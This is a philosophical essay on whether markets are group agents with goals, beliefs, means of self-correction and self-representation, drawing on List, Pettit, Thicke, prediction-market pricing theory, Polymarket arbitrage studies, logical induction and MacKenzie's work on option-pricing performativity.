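An agent doesn't need complete preferences. A woman who has to choose between nursing in Lisbon and teaching in Oslo may be unable to rank the two, even if one paid an extra $100 a year, but she is still an agent. List's definition requires states that encode how the agent would like things to be, but these states need not rank every option. So a market's lack of a utility function does not show that it has no goal.

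An agent does not need fixed goals either. A cat that has just eaten loses interest in mice, and a man who inherits a fortune may take up sailing.

Something that has a goal tries to get around obstacles for as long as it has that goal. A hungry cat, for example, looks for a way round when something comes between it and a mouse. Suppose that A owns all the x and B owns all the y, so that the market equilibrium maximises the equally weighted sum. A thief then moves half of A's x to B. The market settles at a different outcome, which scores 3.09 on that sum instead of 3.60, and trading does nothing to restore the old score. A may call the police, but she does so to get her goods back. An observer who treated the theft as an obstacle to the market's goal would wrongly expect the market to recover the old score. To predict the outcome correctly, he would have to suppose that the theft gave the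 market a new goal.

He also gains little from supposing so. To find the new weights, he needs to know what A and B like and own, which is enough to work out the price directly. The goal is more useful where the weights stay the same, as they do with fixed budgets or with bicycles that have fixed dollar values. There he could estimate the maximand from past trades and use it to predict later ones. But nobody in the market acts to bring about that maximum, and it disappears if a single dealer buys all the bicycles.

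A population that had signed all of Wentworth and Lorell's contracts would be a harder case. John would sometimes have to eat anchovy pizza that he would have vetoed on the day, because the contract served him and David well on average. Ordinary traders never accept a trade on such grounds. Sellers who pursued their joint profit would also have a common goal, and a designer could write one into a market's rules. In each case, though, the goal depends on something that buying and selling alone do not supply, which for John and David is somebody who can hold them to the contract.

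## Prediction market prices as collective beliefs

The argument's second premise is that a market has no beliefs of its own. Journalists often write as though it does. Broncano-Berrocal, in *Pluralistic Summativism about Group Belief*, quotes an example from the internet: "The market is finally starting to believe that Elon Musk will buy Twitter."

Prediction markets are the best case for taking sentences about what a market believes literally. Traders in these markets buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens. Someone who thinks a candidate has a 60% chance of winning expects the contract to pay 60 cents on average, so she will buy it for less and sell it for more. When the price settles at 60 cents, it is natural to say that the market gives the candidate a 60% chance, even if hardly any trader thinks exactly that.

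### Thicke's argument

Thicke (2017), in *Market Epistemology*, argues that markets really do believe things. In outline, the argument runs like this:

1. A group has a genuine belief if it carries out a process that aims at the truth and that no single member controls, and if the result is neither some member's own belief nor a mere report of the average or majority view.
2. Trading in a market is a process of this kind.
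3. So markets have beliefs, and their prices indicate what those beliefs are.

Thicke adds that a market's belief is justified when the traders have enough evidence between them, they have enough incentive to trade on it, sophisticated traders have enough power to counter common biases, and nobody is manipulating the price. On this account, a market can sometimes have knowledge.

Thicke adopts Margaret Gilbert's idea that we should not reduce a group's beliefs to those of its members. On Gilbert's account, a group believes something if and only if its members have jointly committed to accepting it as the group's view. Suppose a philosophy department has to recommend a candidate for a job. None of its members thinks Jane is the most qualified, but they all agree to present her that way because the administration is likely to approve her. For Gilbert, the department believes that Jane is the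 most qualified.

Many philosophers would call this acceptance, which is a policy of treating something as true. People can accept something because it is convenient, but they can't believe it for that reason alone. Broncano-Berrocal describes a dress-code committee that meets a naked king and his menacing guard. When asked whether the king's clothes are suitable for dinner, every member nods. The members have jointly accepted that the clothes are suitable, but it is more accurate to say the committee is lying than that it believes this.

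Thicke agrees that many of Gilbert's examples are cases of acceptance, but thinks courts and markets are different. The philosophy department can decide to call Jane the best candidate, whereas no trader in a large market can decide what a contract will cost.

A market has no beliefs by Gilbert's standard. The buyer and seller of an election contract have not committed themselves to a shared view about who will win, and they probably trade because they disagree. Broncano-Berrocal counts loosely organised groups as a problem for Gilbert, since we say that the passengers on a train believe it is going to London even though they have made no agreement. But each passenger believes it, so we don't need to treat the group as a further believer.

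Thicke's case is more interesting than the train because the market's price may match nobody's belief. That alone proves little, since the average household may contain 2.4 people although no household does. Thicke therefore also needs the claim that a price is more than a summary of what the traders think.

### Aggregate, common and corporate attitudes

List's *Three kinds of collective attitudes* offers a rival account of what we mean when we say that a group believes something. An aggregate attitude is a summary of individual attitudes, such as a majority view or an average. A common attitude is one that every member holds, knows that the others hold, knows that they know this, and so on. For example, a banknote has value because of a common belief that people will accept it. A corporate attitude belongs to a group agent as a whole.

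List classes the price of an election contract as an aggregate attitude. It is not a common attitude, because the traders disagree about the election, and it could be a corporate attitude only if the market were an agent, which is in dispute. Aggregate attitudes can be measured by asking people what they think, as in a poll, or by observing what they are willing to bet, as in a prediction market.

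For List, an aggregate attitude to a claim depends only on the members' attitudes to that claim, or on how they are disposed to bet on it. The court's view on liability in the contract case, however, depends on what the judges think about other questions. If the third judge had accepted the contract and seen no breach, the judges would still have opposed liability by two to one, but the court would have found no liability instead of finding liability.

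A contract's price passes List's test for an aggregate attitude. The price of an election contract depends only on how each trader is disposed to bet on the election, so the traders' other opinions can affect it only by changing how they bet.

A summary of people's views can give some people more weight than others, so a market's belief could still be a summary even if, as Thicke claims, it is not just the average or majority view. Broncano-Berrocal imagines a group of two experts and eight other people, in which each expert's opinion counts for five points and everyone else's for one. The experts outweigh the others by ten points to eight, but the group's view is still a summary of its members' views. A market might work in much the same way, with money as the weight.

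### Which belief a price expresses

Suppose 100 traders have $100 each. Seventy think an event is 75% likely, and the other thirty think it is 5% likely. They can buy a contract that pays $1 if the event happens or one that pays $1 if it doesn't, and the two prices add up to $1.

Suppose first that the traders are risk-neutral, so they care only about their average profit. Each trader stakes everything on whichever contract they think is underpriced. The seventy optimists spend $7,000 on contracts that the event will happen, and the thirty pessimists spend $3,000 on contracts that it won't. Each contract on the event must be matched with one against it, and the pair costs $1 and pays $1. If contracts on the event cost 70 cents and contracts against it cost 30 cents, each group can buy exactly 10,000. The price of a contract on the event is therefore 70 cents.

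Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, proved a general version of this result. If traders are risk-neutral and their budgets are unrelated to their beliefs, the price equals the share of traders who think the event is more likely than the price implies. The price would still be 70 cents if the optimists thought the event 99% likely and the pessimists 69%, for an average belief of 90%, or if they thought it 71% and 1% likely, for an average of 50%. In general, when the price is 70 cents, the average belief can be anywhere from 49% to 91%.

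Manski applies this to a contract that paid out if Saddam Hussein lost power in Iraq by June 2003. In October 2002 it cost 75 cents, and other economists treated such prices as the market's probability of war. On Manski's assumptions, the traders' average estimate could have been anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

Few people would stake everything they own on a contract they think is slightly underpriced. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, consider traders whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth. Such traders bet more as the price moves further from what they believe, but never stake everything unless they are certain. The price is then the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. If 70% of traders put the probability at 75%, the other 30% put it at 5%, and all are equally rich, the price is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.05,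 or 54 cents.

| | Risk-neutral traders | Traders with logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the contract | $0.70 | $0.54 |
| Stake of each optimist | $100 | about $46 |
| Stake of each pessimist | $100 | about $91 |

The pessimists have more influence in the second market because their belief is further from the price. In the first market, a trader who strongly disagrees with the price can stake no more than one who mildly disagrees.

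Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that Manski's assumptions consistently produce the largest gaps between price and average belief. With more typical attitudes to risk and beliefs spread over a range of ten percentage points, the gap is usually within one point. On the eve of the 2004 American presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and polls found that about 62% of the public thought he was more likely to win. Wolfers and Zitzewitz tried several distributions of belief and attitudes to risk that would fit both figures, and the average belief was close to 55% in every case.

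This helps anyone who wants to use prices as forecasts, but it creates a dilemma for Thicke. If the market's belief is the price, its confidence rises from 54% to 70% when the hundred traders stop worrying about risk, although nobody has learned anything about the event. If its belief is instead what the traders think on average, it stays at 54% when the price changes, but it is then the kind of summary that Thicke says it is not.

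Thicke accepts that inferring a market's belief from a price is often difficult and almost always uncertain. In a much-discussed example, studied by Maloney and Mulherin (2003), investors sold shares in the companies that had worked on the space shuttle Challenger after it exploded in 1986. Shares in Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, fell furthest, and six months later a presidential commission identified the seals on those rockets as faulty. One account, which the economist John Quiggin quotes, concludes that "the market was right". But in *Crowds and market caps*, Quiggin (2005) suggests that Thiokol's shares fell furthest because the shuttle programme was going to stop for a long time whatever the cause, which would hurt a rocket specialist much more than the three large contractors with other business.

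People's bets are also an imperfect guide to their beliefs. A nervous man may turn down a bet on rain that he thinks he would win, but we can ask him what he thinks or see whether he packs an umbrella. We can also ask the traders in a market, but they can only tell us their own beliefs, and we would have to choose how to combine them. List points out that there is no fact about a group's aggregate attitude until somebody specifies an aggregation rule. Nobody specifies one for a market, and the rule it in effect follows depends partly on the traders' appetite for risk.

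### Markets that learn

The case for market beliefs looks better when we consider how markets behave over time, because a market can respond to evidence that none of its members takes into account. The clearest example is a market whose traders follow the Kelly criterion, a betting rule that maximises the long-run growth of a bettor's wealth. If the price is m and a trader thinks the event has probability p, she bets the fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of her wealth on it when p is higher than m. When p is lower, she bets (m − p)/m of her wealth against it. Following this rule amounts to having logarithmic utility, so the price is again the wealth-weighted average of the traders' beliefs.

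In a hypothetical market, a daily contract pays $1 if the morning ferry leaves late. Ana and Ben have $100 each, and Chloe has $200. Ana thinks the ferry leaves late 90% of the time, Ben thinks 60%, and Chloe thinks 30%. The price is the average of their beliefs, weighted by each person's share of the money, which is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3, or $0.525. On the first day, the ferry is late.

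| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a late ferry | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Wealth before | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| Stake | $78.95 on late | $15.79 on late | $85.71 against |
| Wealth after | $171.43 | $114.29 | $114.29 |
| Share of all wealth after | 42.9% | 28.6% | 28.6% |

The next day's price is the average with the new weights, about 0.643. If the ferry had been on time, Chloe would have gained and the price would have fallen to about 0.395.

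Suppose an inspector with no money at stake initially thinks the chance of having the right frequency is 25% for Ana, 25% for Ben and 50% for Chloe. Bayes' law, the standard rule for learning from evidence, requires her to multiply each figure by the probability that trader gave to what happened, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. After one late ferry, she should give Ana 42.9%, Ben 28.6% and Chloe 28.6%. These are also the traders' shares of the money, so her new estimate that the ferry will be late is 0.643.

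Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) proved in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* that this always happens. Ana, Ben and Chloe never change their minds, but the market price adjusts to each result because money moves from traders who gave that result a low probability to those who gave it a high one. In a simulation of 100 traders with fixed beliefs spread at random between 0 and 1, the event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds. The distribution of wealth then almost perfectly matched what a Bayesian would believe after seeing those results.

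They also proved a guarantee that holds even if no trader has the right frequency and an adversary picks the outcomes. They measured errors by log loss, the natural logarithm of one divided by the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a forecast of 0.3 gives a loss of about 1.20. The market's total loss can exceed any trader's total by at most the logarithm of one divided by that trader's initial share of the money. Ana began with a quarter, so even if she is the best forecaster, the market's total loss will exceed hers by at most 1.39, however long the market runs.

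The proof works because each trader's wealth reflects how well her forecasts have done. Whatever one trader loses goes to another, so total wealth is fixed and no trader can own more than the total. If the market's forecasts were much worse than Ana's for long enough, her wealth would have to exceed that total.

This is better evidence of belief than a single price, because earlier evidence keeps affecting the price, and by the correct amount. But the result depends on how people bet. Many real bettors stake only part of what the Kelly rule recommends, because they want less risk or doubt their own estimates. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to betting fully on a compromise between one's own estimate and the price. When their simulated traders staked a fifth of the recommended amount, the price stayed volatile and followed recent results too closely, while older results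 had too little effect.

A process can also follow Bayes' law without anyone believing its result. Suppose three strains of bacteria make up 25%, 25% and 50% of a colony. On warm days they multiply in the ratio 9 to 6 to 3, and on cold days in the ratio 1 to 4 to 7. After one warm day, their shares are 42.9%, 28.6% and 28.6%, the same as Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's after the late ferry. Over many days, the make-up of the colony reflects how often it has been warm. Biologists can explain this entirely by how fast each strain grows, without assuming that the colony has beliefs about the weather. Likewise, an economist can explain the price of a ferry contract by who won which bets.

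Neurons follow simple rules too, but we attribute beliefs to people because their representations guide the rest of what they do. So far the ferry market has produced a price but has done nothing else that the price could guide.

### How accurate real prices are

Polymarket and Kalshi, two online exchanges, now provide far more data than earlier prediction markets did. *Two Concepts of Markets* (2026) reports that trading volume rose from a few million dollars in 2023 to a combined $24 billion in April 2026. It also summarises a working paper which found that events priced near 70% happened about 70% of the time, a match that forecasters call good calibration.

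Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to take a coat. Overall calibration also depends on the mix of contracts. Sport makes up 80% of trading on Kalshi and politics 4%, compared with 39% and 32% on Polymarket. A market's overall calibration may therefore reflect its accuracy on sport more than on elections or wars.

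According to the same summary, a small minority of traders seem to be responsible for the accuracy. This fits both the Kelly model, in which traders with the best records gain money and influence, and Thicke's condition that sophisticated traders have enough power to counter common biases. But it makes the popular idea of a wise crowd less plausible. If most traders could leave without making the price less accurate, they contribute little to the market's supposed belief.

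The price may also miss some opinions. Hassoun points out in a doctoral thesis at the University of York that the visible orders in markets with few traders often leave out moderate beliefs. A trader who thinks a contract priced at 54 cents is worth 55 has little reason to place a bet. The visible orders may then come mainly from people with stronger views, so an observer has to estimate what the others think.

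The Kelly mathematics applies to AI traders as well as human ones. But money cannot move from worse forecasters to better ones if everybody makes the same forecast. If every trader relied on the same AI model, the price would match that model's estimate, including its errors.

A prediction market's accuracy is more relevant to whether it can have knowledge than to whether it can have beliefs, because people hold many inaccurate beliefs and a thermometer can be accurate without believing anything.

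### Whether belief requires consciousness

In *Consciousness, Belief, and the Group Mind Hypothesis*, Overgaard and Salice (2019) argue that believing a claim requires being disposed, under suitable conditions, to consciously judge it true. You believe Paris is the capital of France even when asleep, because you would judge it true if you woke up and considered the question. If groups are not conscious, they can't make such judgments, so they have no beliefs.

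Overgaard and Salice reach this conclusion by arguing that endorsing a claim consists at least partly in being disposed to judge it true consciously. Representing a claim and working out what follows from it aren't enough, because someone can do both while assuming the claim in order to refute it. They argue that acting on a claim isn't enough either. A military commander without reliable reports may assume that the enemy holds a nearby hill and give all the orders he would give if he believed it, though he has no settled view.

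They draw a comparison with an English speaker who can hear that "My phone is cheaper than the one have you" is ungrammatical but cannot state the rule. Something in her mind may represent the rule and influence what she says. But she cannot answer when someone asks her about the rule itself, so she doesn't believe it.

Someone who thinks that groups can believe might dispute what the commander example shows. The commander gives the same orders as a believer, but he would probably be more willing to pay for a scout to check the hill and less willing to bet his savings on what the scout will find. Differences in what people are disposed to do may therefore separate belief from assumption without any appeal to consciousness. Overgaard and Salice could answer that a stubborn or secretive commander might behave like a believer in these ways too.

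Their argument applies to other groups as well as markets. If it succeeds, courts and companies have no beliefs either, and Pettit and List are wrong about group agents in general. List's definition of agency does not require consciousness, and he allows that even a thermostat might count as a trivial agent, with beliefs and desires about the temperature. Gilbert agrees that groups can believe without feeling anything, but she denies that "belief" means the same for groups as for individuals.

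Overgaard and Salice allow that groups might have states that resemble beliefs and play some of the same roles, as an English speaker's grasp of grammar does. Such states may be enough for agency. Pettit's robot probably never judges anything consciously, but its record of where the objects are guides its arm.

### Whether belief must guide action

A price does not guide a market the way the robot's record guides its arm. People can use the ferry contract's price of 52.5 cents to decide whether to leave home later or book a seat on the bus, but the market makes no such decisions. List remarks that aggregate attitudes are mainly summaries for whoever wants to use them and need not guide what the group does.

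Someone might reply that some believers can't act. A patient who is completely paralysed still has beliefs about the people around her bed. But she also wants things, and if she recovered, her beliefs would affect how she tried to get them. To say what a market would do if it could act on its belief about the ferry, we would first have to say what it wants, and trading alone does not seem to give it a goal.

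A market does not act through its members in the way that a court does. Members of a group agent normally act on the group's view whether or not they share it. A court's bailiffs, for example, enforce its ruling even if they privately think it is wrong. Traders instead produce the market price by acting on their disagreement with it. Ana buys the ferry contract because she thinks 52.5 cents is too low, and Chloe bets against it because she thinks it is too high. If they both adopted the market's estimate as their own, then under the Kelly rule, neither would bet at all.

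People outside a prediction market act on its prices. According to *How Markets Price Reality*, these prices feed back into news coverage and the work of institutions. A ferry company could also adopt a rule to hire another mechanic whenever the price of a contract on a late departure rises above 60 cents. The price would then guide the company's actions even if every manager disagreed with it, and List allows that an institution can give an aggregate attitude such a role.

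But under a rule of this kind, the company uses the price in forming its view of its own ferries. In the same way, a ship's captain who turns for harbour when her barometer falls believes that a storm is coming, and we don't need to suppose that the barometer believes it too.

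## Arbitrage as the correction of inconsistent prices

Arbitrage seems to give markets something like a means of correcting their own inconsistencies. The argument's third premise is that they have no such means. List and Pettit think a group agent needs one because majority votes can conflict, as in the contract case.

### The discursive dilemma

In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit gives the example of three judges who must decide whether to order a retrial. The law requires one if the first trial relied on inadmissible evidence or if the defendant confessed under duress.

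| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but a majority rejects each of the two grounds for a retrial and a majority still votes to order one. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit suggest several ways for groups to avoid it. Members can hold straw polls to see how the group is likely to vote, or vote on the grounds first and derive the conclusion from the results.

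In *Group Agency and Individualism*, the philosopher Carol Rovane (2014) finds it odd to start from voting and then patch it, because "mere aggregation is not itself a rational process". People often vote the same way for different reasons, and those reasons lead them to vote differently on other questions. For example, Judges A and B both want a retrial, but each rejects the other's reason for it.

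Rovane describes how her department at Columbia reviewed its requirements for the doctorate. Some members wanted two foreign languages, and others wanted only a dissertation. Separate votes on each requirement might have produced a set that made no sense as a whole, and the director of graduate studies could have explained it to students only by saying that majorities had voted for it. Instead, the members had to pool everything that anyone thought relevant and work out together what it supported. If they decided that a language requirement was useless without a high level of proficiency, they also had to consider whether the same was true of logic.

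By this standard, a market looks even worse than a vote, since traders don't have to give reasons. But prices have one advantage over verdicts, because an average of consistent probabilities is itself consistent. Suppose three traders hold the judges' views and count equally in every price. A contract on each ground then costs 33 cents and a contract on the retrial costs 67 cents, and these prices are consistent. Prices can become inconsistent when different people trade different contracts, or when the same people bet more heavily on some contracts than on others.

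### How arbitrage repairs a contradiction

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if it rains on Saturday costs 40 cents, and a contract that pays $1 if it rains on either day of the weekend costs 25 cents. These prices can't both be right, because the weekend contract pays whenever the Saturday contract does. A trader who sells the Saturday contract and buys the weekend contract takes in 15 cents at once.

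| Weather | She pays on the Saturday contract | She receives from the weekend contract | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rain | $0 | $0 | $0.15 |
| Rain on Saturday | $1 | $1 | $0.15 |
| Rain on Sunday only | $0 | $1 | $1.15 |

Since she can't lose, she has reason to repeat the trade as often as she can. Her sales push the Saturday price down and her purchases push the weekend price up, until the weekend contract costs at least as much as the Saturday one.

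She doesn't need to know anything about the weather, and her trades don't show which price was wrong. The two prices might meet at 27 cents or at 38, depending on how many traders are waiting to buy or sell at each price. If they meet at 33 cents, the sure profit is gone, but the prices now imply that there is no chance of rain only on Sunday. A trader with a view about Sunday's weather has to correct that, and has to take a risk in doing it.

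### Arbitrage on Polymarket

*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) looked for arbitrage trades on Polymarket. The data covered markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025, a period that included the American presidential election. The paper estimated that traders made about $39.6 million from inconsistent prices.

| Inconsistency | Example | Estimated profit |
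|---|---|---|
| "Yes" and "no" on one question don't add up to $1 | Each costs 45 cents | $10.6 million |
| "Yes" on every possible outcome doesn't add up to $1 | Three candidates cost 30 cents each | $29.0 million |
| Markets on linked questions disagree | A win costs 50 cents, but all the possible winning margins together cost 45 | $95,000 |

Of the 17,218 questions, 7,051 at some point had "yes" and "no" prices inconsistent enough to offer a profit of at least five cents on the dollar. The most successful account made about $2 million from 4,049 transactions. Saguillo and colleagues think the busiest accounts behaved like bots.

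Some of these profits may not have come from true arbitrage. Saguillo and colleagues grouped trades that a user made within about an hour. Within that hour, someone might buy "yes" at 50 cents and then, after news that makes the event more likely, buy "no" at 40 cents. She has locked in 10 cents, but she would have faced a loss if the news had gone the other way.

Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, used stricter criteria and found only $291,424 of profit for the same period. They counted a trade only if the trader assembled the whole set of contracts within ten minutes, or within about ten seconds if the trader then exchanged the set through Polymarket's conversion tool. They also left out mismatches between "yes" and "no" prices on a single question, because Polymarket treats an offer to buy one as an offer to sell the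 other. In a week of data, they found 20 such mismatches in more than 308 million messages and attributed them to glitches in the data feed.

The conversion tool shows how much price correction can depend on a platform's rules. In an election with candidates A, B and C, a "no" on A and a "no" on B together pay $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins. A dollar in cash plus a "yes" on C pays the same. Polymarket lets traders exchange the two "no" contracts for the dollar and the "yes" at any time, but it doesn't offer the reverse exchange. A trader who finds that "no" contracts are too cheap can therefore immediately get most of her money back and reuse it. If "yes" contracts are too cheap, she usually has to buy one for every candidate and wait for the result.

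In sample hours from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 episodes in which the "yes" side was too cheap and only 36 in which the "no" side was. This fits the idea that easier arbitrage keeps prices more consistent, though other differences between the two sides might contribute. The typical profit from a conversion also fell, from about $1 up to July 2024 to about 8 cents by early 2026, which suggests that more traders were competing to make these corrections.

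### Why inconsistencies last

Gebele and colleagues also measured how long inconsistencies lasted, and 366 of the 624 episodes they timed lasted at least 50 minutes. One reason is that arbitrage ties up money. On Polymarket, a trader sells the Saturday contract by buying "no" on Saturday for 60 cents. If she also buys the weekend contract for 25 cents, she has paid 85 cents for a package that will be worth at least $1 on Monday. Few investments are better than that. But if a package costs 97 cents and pays $1 after an election two years away, she may prefer a savings account.

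The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, whom Gebele and colleagues cite, described a more serious limit in 1997. Many arbitrageurs invest other people's money, and their clients judge them by recent results. Suppose a fund buys many of the 85-cent packages, and then the Saturday price rises to 50 cents while the weekend price falls to 20. Each package is now worth 70 cents, so the fund has lost 18% on paper, although it is still certain to profit if it waits. Clients who see only the loss may withdraw their money and force the fund to sell. Its sales push the Saturday price higher and the weekend price lower. Arbitrageurs can therefore run out of capital just when prices are most inconsistent.

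Traders also have to find the inconsistencies. According to Saguillo and colleagues, a naive comparison of one market with *n* outcomes and another with *m* takes on the order of 2<sup>*n*+*m*</sup> steps, or about a million for two markets with ten outcomes each. They therefore compared only markets with the same topic and closing date, merged the less popular outcomes, and asked a language model which combinations of results were possible. The model classed 1,576 of 46,360 pairs of election markets as linked, but after further checks, some by hand, only 13 met their definition. Among other errors, the model sometimes confused the popular vote with the electoral college.

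A newer model would probably make fewer such mistakes, and a clever search can skip most of the steps a naive one takes. But the general problem is hard even when every price is $0 or $1. A trader then has to work out whether a set of statements could all be true together, which is computer scientists' standard example of a hard problem.

### Logical induction

People can't check all their beliefs against one another either, so perfect consistency is too strict a standard for a market. A more reasonable standard would allow for limited time and computing power. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines such a standard using an imaginary market.

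"Logical Induction" describes a reasoner that assigns a probability to every statement in a mathematical language, including those not yet proved. Each day the reasoner publishes its probability for each statement as the price of a contract that pays $1 if the statement is true, and it must buy and sell at that price. Meanwhile, a slower process produces proofs. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. A strategy is efficient if the time it needs to choose its trades on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

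Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader can buy one contract a day. Once the proof appears, she gains 50 cents every day forever, so the reasoner fails the test.

Arbitrageurs can also profit from statements that will never be settled. Suppose mathematicians can prove that at least one of two statements is true, but can't prove either one. If contracts on the two statements cost 20 and 30 cents, ten of each cost $5 in total and are together worth at least $10.

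Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor's prices become fully consistent in the limit. If the price of some statement kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must eventually settle. The settled prices must also be consistent with each other. For example, if one statement implies another, it can't end up with the higher price, because a trader could then exploit the difference every day, as the arbitrageur did with the rain contracts.

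They also gave an algorithm that meets the standard. Each day it combines the strategies of a growing number of simulated traders, with limits on how much each can lose. It then searches for prices at which the combination would make almost no money. The simulated traders can be simple. One might only detect that a statement and its double negation have different prices, without interpreting either statement.

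The strategies have to respond smoothly to prices, because otherwise there might be no suitable prices. For example, a statement could be true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. If traders all bought below 50 cents and all sold at 50 or above, no price would balance their orders. If their orders instead change gradually from buying to selling as the price rises, there is a price at which they do neither.

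This is an existence proof, not a description of any real exchange. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not intended for practical use, and they proved that no program can calculate in advance how long a logical inductor will take to become confident of each provable statement. Real arbitrageurs, unlike the simulated ones, also need somebody to pay them.

The result still shows that many narrow, self-interested corrections can add up to a consistent whole, but it doesn't show that a market is a reasoner. In a shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) interpret a reasoner's beliefs as market prices, not the reverse. Their algorithm also makes no decisions, even about which statements to consider next, so it doesn't fully meet List's definition of an agent.

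### Whether the correction is the market's own

If the third premise means that nothing in a market removes inconsistencies, it is false, because arbitrageurs do. Someone who denies that markets are agents might object that the market doesn't correct itself if arbitrageurs act only for their own profit. But we say that a company corrected its books even if the accountant who found a duplicate invoice cared only about her salary.

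A better reply is that the accountant is responsible for keeping the books right. If she ignores the duplicate invoice, she has failed the company, and it can replace her. An arbitrageur has no duty to correct prices. She wants the rain prices to stay inconsistent until she has bought everything she can afford, so she has good reason to keep quiet about them. If the exchange charged 20 cents for each pair of trades, the 15-cent contradiction could last all week with every trader aware of it, and none of them would have neglected a duty.

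Rovane thinks that a rational agent is committed to resolving contradictions among its own beliefs, and so it can criticise itself and accept criticism from others. If a lawyer points out that a court has rejected both grounds for a retrial and ordered one anyway, the judges can admit that the court made a mistake. Traders who are told about the rain prices may be grateful for the tip, but none of them has a mistake to admit on the market's behalf.

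However, Rovane limits her account to agents that can reflect on their reasons, and Pettit's robot cannot. If the robot registered one cube in two places, it could delete the older record without regarding the contradiction as a fault. A defender of market agency could say that arbitrage is a similar routine, but deleting the record helps the robot get the cube into the bin. Consistent rain prices may help a farmer decide when to cut hay, and they end the arbitrageur's profits, but it is hard to name anything they help the market do.

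## Beliefs about the market that change the market

The argument's fourth premise is that a market has no representation of itself. Even if true, this counts only against the demanding kind of agency that Pettit calls personal. The premise is also less obvious than it looks, because markets are full of representations of markets. Traders study charts of past prices, exchanges publish indices, and banks run software that models how prices move. These representations can change the market they describe, much as a man who thinks he is bad at exams may do worse in them.

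### Self-fulfilling beliefs and reflexivity

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert K. Merton described an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank was sound, but a rumour spread that it was insolvent, so depositors queued to withdraw their money and the bank failed. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false view of a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true.

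He noted that a prophecy can also defeat itself, which often happens in financial markets. If traders learn that a $100 share will cost $110 tomorrow, they buy it today until most of the rise has already happened. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) contrasts this with the weather, which is the same whether or not anyone forecasts it.

The investor George Soros (2014), in *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle*, uses "reflexivity" to mean the loop in which traders' beliefs move prices and prices move their beliefs. People try both to understand their situation and to change it to their advantage, and each effort can interfere with the other. "It is raining" is true or false whatever anyone thinks, but saying "I love you" may affect how the listener behaves, and her response may change how the speaker feels. Similarly, when lenders think houses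 are safe collateral, they lend more, buyers use the loans to bid up house prices, and the higher prices seem to confirm the lenders' belief.

In Soros's account of reflexivity, there are as many subjective views as there are thinking participants. He does not add one for the market, although the word "reflexive" may suggest that a market reflects on itself. He uses a separate term, "self-reflexivity", for the exceptional case of a person who thinks about who she is and changes as a result. A loop between beliefs and events can arise without self-reflection, even when only the individuals involved have beliefs. When drivers hear on the radio that the bridge is jammed, they take the tunnel until it is jammed too.

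### The option formula

A market might also contain a representation of itself outside any trader's head. Using a theory or forecast of a market can change that market, an effect called performativity. The sociologist Michel Callon argued that economics "performs, shapes and formats the economy", and the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, tested the idea on financial markets. Using a theory may make the market more like the theory, which MacKenzie calls Barnesian performativity after the sociologist Barry Barnes, or less like it, which he calls counterperformativity. He adds that a model built into software or routines can affect a market even if the people using them have never heard of the model.

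MacKenzie's main example is a formula for pricing options that Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton, the sociologist's son, developed around 1970. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a set price. Suppose a share costs $100, will cost either $120 or $80 in a year, and anyone can borrow money without interest. An option to buy the share for $100 will then be worth $20 or nothing. A trader can get the same result by buying half a share with $40 of borrowed money and $10 of her own. In a year her half share will be worth $60 or $40, which leaves her with $20 or nothing after she repays the loan. The option should therefore also cost $10.

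The full model lets the share price move continuously, so the trader has to keep adjusting her shares and her loan. She can observe every input except the share's volatility, meaning how much its price will fluctuate. But she can work backwards from the price of an option. If the option above costs $13, that is the right price for a share that will rise or fall by $26 instead of $20. Traders call the volatility they infer this way "implied volatility".

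When the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened on 26 April 1973, options cost 30–40% more than the model implied. MacKenzie and Bamford, in *Counterperformativity*, quote Mathew Gladstein, a trader who had hired Scholes and Merton to calculate prices for him. He phoned Scholes and said, "Your model is a joke." Scholes checked the figures and persuaded him that the options were overpriced, and Gladstein asked his firm for more money so he could sell them. Prices soon fell towards the level the model implied.

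Black also sold traders sheets of theoretical prices, with instructions for finding two options on the same shares that had different implied volatilities. A trader could buy the cheaper option and sell the more expensive one. This trade, which traders called spreading, tends to bring the two volatilities together. Under the model they should be equal, because volatility is a property of the share, not of the option. The economist Mark Rubinstein checked this against the exchange's records and found that it broadly held. MacKenzie and Bamford suggest that it held partly because traders had been using the model.

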